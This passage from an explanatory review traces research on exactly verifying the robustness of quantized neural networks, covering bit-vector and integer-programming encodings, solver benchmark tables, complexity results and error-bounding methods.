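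The sums are equal because the words are long enough to hold every intermediate result. On some hardware, the order would matter. If an accumulator caps sums at 127, for example, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Floating-point addition also depends on the order because it rounds after each step. A verifier for either kind of arithmetic would have to add in the same order as the chip.

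The balanced layout made the solver much faster, but Giacobbe and colleagues don't explain why. In the May preprint, they infer only that the solver doesn't rearrange long sums this way by itself. They gave every intermediate sum the same word length, so shorter words can't be the reason. The layout may help because fixing one pixel affects the total after a few additions instead of hundreds, but they didn't test this.

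### Running times in 2020

Giacobbe and colleagues tried both layouts on the 890-neuron digit classifier with four general-purpose solvers. They allowed 16 hours per problem and ran 14 problems at a time on a 14-core machine with 64 GB of memory. The table gives the median times.

| Solver and layout | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolector, linear | 3h 25m | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
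| Boolector, balanced | 18m | 1h 29m | 3h 41m | 5h 34m | 8h 58m |
| Z3, either layout | timeout | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| CVC4, either layout | out of memory | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| Yices2, either layout | timeout | not run | not run | not run | not run |

At 6 bits, the balanced layout is about 11 times faster, and beyond 6 bits it is the only one that finishes. Giacobbe and colleagues say each extra bit roughly doubles the time. That is fair as an average, but going from 6 to 7 bits multiplies the time by five, and each of the last two steps multiplies it by only about 1.5.

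The medians probably make the method look somewhat faster than it was, because the May preprint gives the same five figures for only the 244 samples that every method finished. The whole robustness experiment took 8,009 hours of processor time, or 334 days. Reluplex, working on the real-valued network, solved most samples almost instantly. Exactness therefore required a great deal of computation, even on a network that was tiny by the image-recognition standards of the time.

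Verifying the convolutional network of 2,238 neurons was feasible only at 6 bits. With a limit of 24 hours per sample and changes of one grey level, Giacobbe and colleagues report a median runtime of 3h 39m, and 2 of 198 samples timed out. With changes of two levels, the median rose to 5h 31m and 34 of 195 samples timed out. At 7 bits, most samples timed out according to the preprint, and all of them did according to the published paper. Reluplex didn't help here either, because it failed on the real-valued version due to numerical instability.

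These times reflect the solvers of 2019 and early 2020 as much as the formula. After bit-blasting, Boolector passes the problem to a separate program for Boolean logic. Later in 2020, Henzinger and colleagues reran the balanced encoding on a 6-bit network with the same layer sizes as the 890-neuron classifier. Switching that program from Lingeling to the newer CaDiCaL raised the number of solved samples from 63 to 92 out of 99 for changes of one grey level, and from 0 to 20 for changes of two levels.

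## What did later researchers keep, improve and correct?

Later researchers cite the 2020 paper mainly as the reason to verify the quantized network itself. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that no proof about the real-valued or 32-bit floating-point network guarantees anything about the integer version. Zhang and colleagues use the result to argue against verifying the real-valued network with existing tools and then bounding how far the quantized outputs stray from the original ones. They object that the tools for the second step are incomplete, and that quantization can make a vulnerable network robust, in which case the first step fails even though the quantized network is robust.

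Floating-point networks have a similar problem. Also in 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard took a network that was provably robust in real arithmetic and constructed attacks on its floating-point version. According to Henzinger and colleagues, these attacks exploited subtle numerical differences between the two versions. Giacobbe and colleagues' term for such cases is false negatives, and they show that a real-number proof isn't safe to rely on even at 32 bits. But Jia and Rinard had to craft their counterexamples, while Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner found false negatives among ordinary test images.

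### Finding each neuron's range first

Henzinger and colleagues took the balanced bit-vector encoding as their baseline and added a preliminary step, *interval analysis*. It starts from the permitted range of each pixel and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each neuron could take.

The earlier Q2 neuron has integer weights 3 and −5, a bias of 2 and a cap of 28. If its first input is between 6 and 8 and its second is between 1 and 3, the weighted sum is between 18 − 15 = 3 and 24 − 5 = 19. Shifting the sum by two places and adding the bias gives a result between 2 and 6. The clamp has no effect because this range is within the limits of 0 and 28.

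Like any over-approximation, these ranges can be too wide. The cap limits how far the overestimates can grow, which is one reason Henzinger and colleagues chose plain intervals over more complex shapes.

They then simplify the formula in three ways:

- They remove every branch of the clamp that the ranges rule out. In the example, both nested "if" conditions disappear. (Anyone who reimplements this should check the printed list of cases. The condition for removing the whole clamp should be that the lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound at most the cap, but the paper has the two bounds the wrong way round.)
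- They give each sum only as many bits as its range requires, which is $1+\log_2(\max\{|lb|,|ub|\}+1)$, rounded up, for a range from $lb$ to $ub$. The sum in the example needs 6 bits. Their formula for the worst case would give it 14 in a 6-bit network.
- They reuse multiplications. If the formula already contains $3x$, a shift by one place gives $6x$. Repeated weights are common at low precision: if 64 connections leave a pixel and their 6-bit weights are spread evenly over the 64 possible values, only about 41 of the weights will be different.

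The next table gives the number of MNIST samples solved on a 6-bit network, with Lingeling or the newer CaDiCaL as the Boolean program.

| Largest change per pixel | Samples | 2020 encoding, Lingeling | 2020 encoding, CaDiCaL | Simplified encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 grey levels | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 grey levels | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 grey levels | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
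| Median time | | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |

Henzinger and colleagues give no unit for the times in their table, but it must be seconds, because the simplified method took 7.9 hours in total for its 318 solved samples, or about 89 seconds each, and the table lists its mean as 90. The median time therefore fell from almost two and a half hours to 47 minutes with the newer Boolean program, and then to 5 seconds with the simplified encoding.

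The medians cover only solved samples, so the simplified method's median includes many hard cases that the baseline never finished. The real gain is therefore larger than the ratio of the medians. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the simplified method solved 194 of 264 samples, while the 2020 encoding solved 52 with CaDiCaL and 2 with Lingeling.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the changes by switching them off one at a time. The method still solved 316 MNIST samples without the reuse of multiplications and 315 without the shorter words, but only 88 without the simplified clamp. The 2020 encoding had solved 115 with the same Boolean solver, so the other two changes seem to do slight harm without the simplified clamp. They suspect that both changes create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the solver's initial local search.

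### From bit-vectors to integer inequalities

Zhang and colleagues' tool, QVIP, replaces bit-vectors with *integer linear programming*, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A quantized neuron's output changes in steps, so QVIP gives each step a variable that must be 0 or 1.

Take a neuron with only four possible outputs, 0 to 3, which rounds to the nearest integer. If $z$ is its scaled sum, including the bias, and $M$ is a very large number, four constraints describe its output $y$:

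$$v_0+v_1+v_2+v_3=1, \qquad y=v_1+2v_2+3v_3,$$

$$z<0.5v_0+1.5v_1+2.5v_2+Mv_3, \qquad z\ge -Mv_0+0.5v_1+1.5v_2+2.5v_3.$$

The first constraint selects exactly one step. If $z$ is 1.8, which lies between 1.5 and 2.5, only $v_2=1$ satisfies the two inequalities, and the output is 2. A negative $z$ selects the lowest step and a very large one selects the highest, so the same constraints also clamp the output.

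The maximum number of these variables per neuron doubles with each added bit, from 64 at 6 bits to 1,024 at 10. Interval analysis again keeps the number manageable by removing the variables for steps that a neuron can't reach. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, one neuron keeps only 9 of its 64 variables. They also close the gap that the 2020 formula left for ties.

They compared QVIP with the 2021 bit-vector tool on 6-bit networks, with a limit of two hours per task. The table shows the share of MNIST tasks solved, with QVIP restricted to one processor thread.

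| Neurons per layer | Method | 1 grey level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 64, 10 | Bit-vectors | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 784, 100, 10 | Bit-vectors | 83.7% | 22% | 4.2% | 0% |
| | QVIP | 100% | 97% | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| 784, 64, 32, 10 | Bit-vectors | 42% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | QVIP | 98% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report that QVIP was two orders of magnitude faster on the tasks that both tools solved. Their figures for these three networks and a fourth trained on Fashion-MNIST add up to 13.7 hours for the bit-vector tool and less than two and a half minutes for QVIP, a factor of about 340.

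The table's first network comes from Henzinger and colleagues, whose 2021 paper describes it as having a second hidden layer of 32 neurons. Their count of 52,650 parameters is consistent with that layer, but Zhang and colleagues list the network without it. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the 2021 speed-ups come from a smaller network than the paper describes. This could matter a lot, since the bit-vector tool solved only 42% of the easiest tasks on a network that definitely had the extra layer.

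Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, mention a further improvement, a 2024 method by Huang and colleagues that uses heuristic search and outperforms an approach based purely on integer linear programming.

### More bits and more robust samples

The QVIP finding that robustness rises with the number of bits comes from networks that Zhang and colleagues trained at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits with quantization-aware training. For the network with 100 hidden neurons, accuracy stayed between 97.35% and 97.58%. For the network with 64 hidden neurons, they searched for the largest change to each image that the network could withstand. The average was 5 grey levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits, although the search finished for only 59 of the 100 images at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits.

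In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues say that post-training quantization doesn't bring the same improvement. The 2020 measurements don't support that contrast, because total robustness also rose with the number of bits there, even though some individual samples lost robustness as bits were added. A rising total is therefore compatible with non-monotonic samples under either kind of training.

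The QVIP experiments couldn't have settled the matter anyway. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit width, so their 8-bit and 6-bit networks differ in more than rounding. The robustness shares also count only the tasks that QVIP solved. For changes of up to 10 grey levels, it solved all tasks on the 8-bit network with 100 hidden neurons but only 28% on the 6-bit version.

The 8-bit network was easier to verify than the 6-bit one, which is surprising because each extra bit had roughly doubled the solving time in 2020. QVIP took an average of 0.79 seconds per solved task at 8 bits and 1,107 seconds at 6 bits. Zhang and colleagues observed that tasks are hardest when the permitted change is close to the largest the network can withstand. A more robust network has its hard cases at larger changes, which probably explains the difference. When the permitted change was 30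 grey levels, QVIP's success rate on the 8-bit network fell to 62%.

### Is the quantized problem harder in theory?

The early tools could have been slow because their methods were poor or because the problem was harder. Complexity theory can compare the difficulty of the problems themselves. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. *PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that it includes much harder problems than NP does. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

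Verifying real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete for properties made of linear inequalities. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the property may use logical operations on whole words and the word length is written in binary.

Their proof turns logical statements with "for every" and "there is" into networks. One example is "for every $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from $x$", where both are 0 or 1. The network uses 2-bit words, with one bit for each value of $x$. The word for $x$ is always 01, and the solver chooses the word for $y$. It can choose 10, which differs from 01 in both bits, so the statement is true. In "there is a $y$ that differs from every $x$", $y$ can't depend on $x$, so its word must be 00 or 11. Each of these agrees with 01 in one bit, so the statement is false.

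With $k$ "for every" variables, the words need $2^k$ bits. A puzzle with 100 of them requires neurons that hold words of more than $10^{30}$ bits, which no computer could store. The network's description stays short because the word length, $2^{100}$, takes only 101 binary digits to write down. Sälzer and colleagues noted in 2025 that the result depends on writing the word length this compactly, and that the problem would presumably be in NP if the size of the input grew with the word length itself.

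In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (May 2026), Eric Alsmann, Martin Lange and Marco Sälzer complain of a "widespread misunderstanding" of the 2021 theorem. It proves hardness but not completeness, and it concerns a richer kind of property than the linear inequalities used for real-valued networks. They then work out the main cases:

| What the verifier receives | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
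|---|---|---|
| A network that is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An unquantized network and a fixed-point word length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An unquantized network and a floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

The jump to PSPACE requires both a richer property and a word length given separately as a short binary number. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer attribute it to the richer properties and not to quantization, but in their own table bit-vector properties stay in NP when the network is already quantized. Henzinger and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that their logic could express more than ordinary specifications need.

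The robustness question from the 2020 paper belongs in the first row, under linear properties. The network is already quantized, the permitted inputs form a box, and an attack succeeds if it gives a wrong class a higher score than the right one. An engineer can check each wrong class separately, which keeps every question linear. The attack itself is the certificate, because anyone can run the altered image through the integer network and check its output. If the real-valued network and the word length are given separately, the second row applies, and the problem is still NP-complete.

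PSPACE-hardness therefore doesn't explain why the 2020 method was so slow. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer conclude that verifiers for quantized networks are feasible with no asymptotic overhead over verifiers for real-valued networks. This conclusion is too strong, because the best known methods for two NP-complete problems can still differ greatly in running time. Rounding also rules out the shortcut of fixing every neuron's state and solving a linear program.

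### Bounding the error instead

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (November 2026), by Robert Debbas, Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot, still describes exact methods as hard to scale, and instead computes a bound on the difference between the real-valued and quantized outputs. With such a bound, a proof about the real-valued network can carry over to the quantized one. If no output changes by more than $\delta$, and the right class always leads by more than $2\delta$ in the real-valued network, it also wins in the quantized one. If the lead is smaller, the bound doesn't establish whether the right class still wins.

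Their method represents the possible values of all neurons as a *zonotope*, in which each neuron's value is a central number plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share noise terms, so $x-x$ is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic would give a range. Rounding adds a new noise term, and Debbas, Goubault and Putot found a way to cover both rounding and clamping with a single term. A second version adds linear inequalities that exclude some impossible outputs, and uses linear programming to compute the final bounds.

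They tested both versions on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. For input changes of up to 3/256, the version with inequalities confined the error to an interval of average width 1.4 and took 94 milliseconds. The symbolic analysis from an earlier tool, QEBVerif, gave a width of 8.5 in 422 milliseconds. For changes of up to 26/256, QEBVerif's analysis gave the narrower interval, with a width of 435 compared with 706 for the new method.

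These large bounds are not very informative about quantization. At 19/256, changing the number of bits changes the width of the bounds from either zonotope version by less than 0.3%, although rounding errors shrink as bits are added. Most of the width must therefore come from the approximations in the analysis. An engineer could use the method to confirm that quantization does little harm over a small region, but would need a more precise method for a larger one.

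### Quantized networks as proofs

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, used the 2020 encoding for a different purpose, to prove that a circuit will keep doing something forever, for example that a buffer will always become full again. They train a small network to assign a number to each state of the circuit. If the number drops at every clock cycle until the buffer is full, the buffer must eventually fill, because the number can't keep dropping forever. In their example, the number starts at 14 just after the buffer has been full and reaches 1 when the buffer is full again.

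A solver then has to check that no possible clock cycle breaks this rule. Circuits work with fixed-length words, and solvers often perform poorly when a formula mixes these with real numbers. So the researchers quantize the network and write it as a bit-vector formula, using the same sum, shift, bias and clamp as the 2020 paper. They also add up positive and negative weights separately, because negative numbers slowed their solver considerably, and replace multiplications with shifts and additions.

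Quantization can't invalidate the proof here, because the quantized network is itself the proof. If rounding changes the numbers too much, the solver finds a clock cycle that breaks the rule, and the researchers add that cycle to the training data and try again. They had to do this in only four tasks.

The method completed 180 of 194 verification tasks, with a limit of five hours each, using networks with hidden layers of just 8 and 5 neurons. The leading commercial tool completed 156, and the better of two academic tools completed 117. The method failed on all ten versions of a display controller because training stalled before the network satisfied the rule on its training data. Checking the network took longer than training it on 97% of the tasks, so faster solvers for quantized networks would help this method too.
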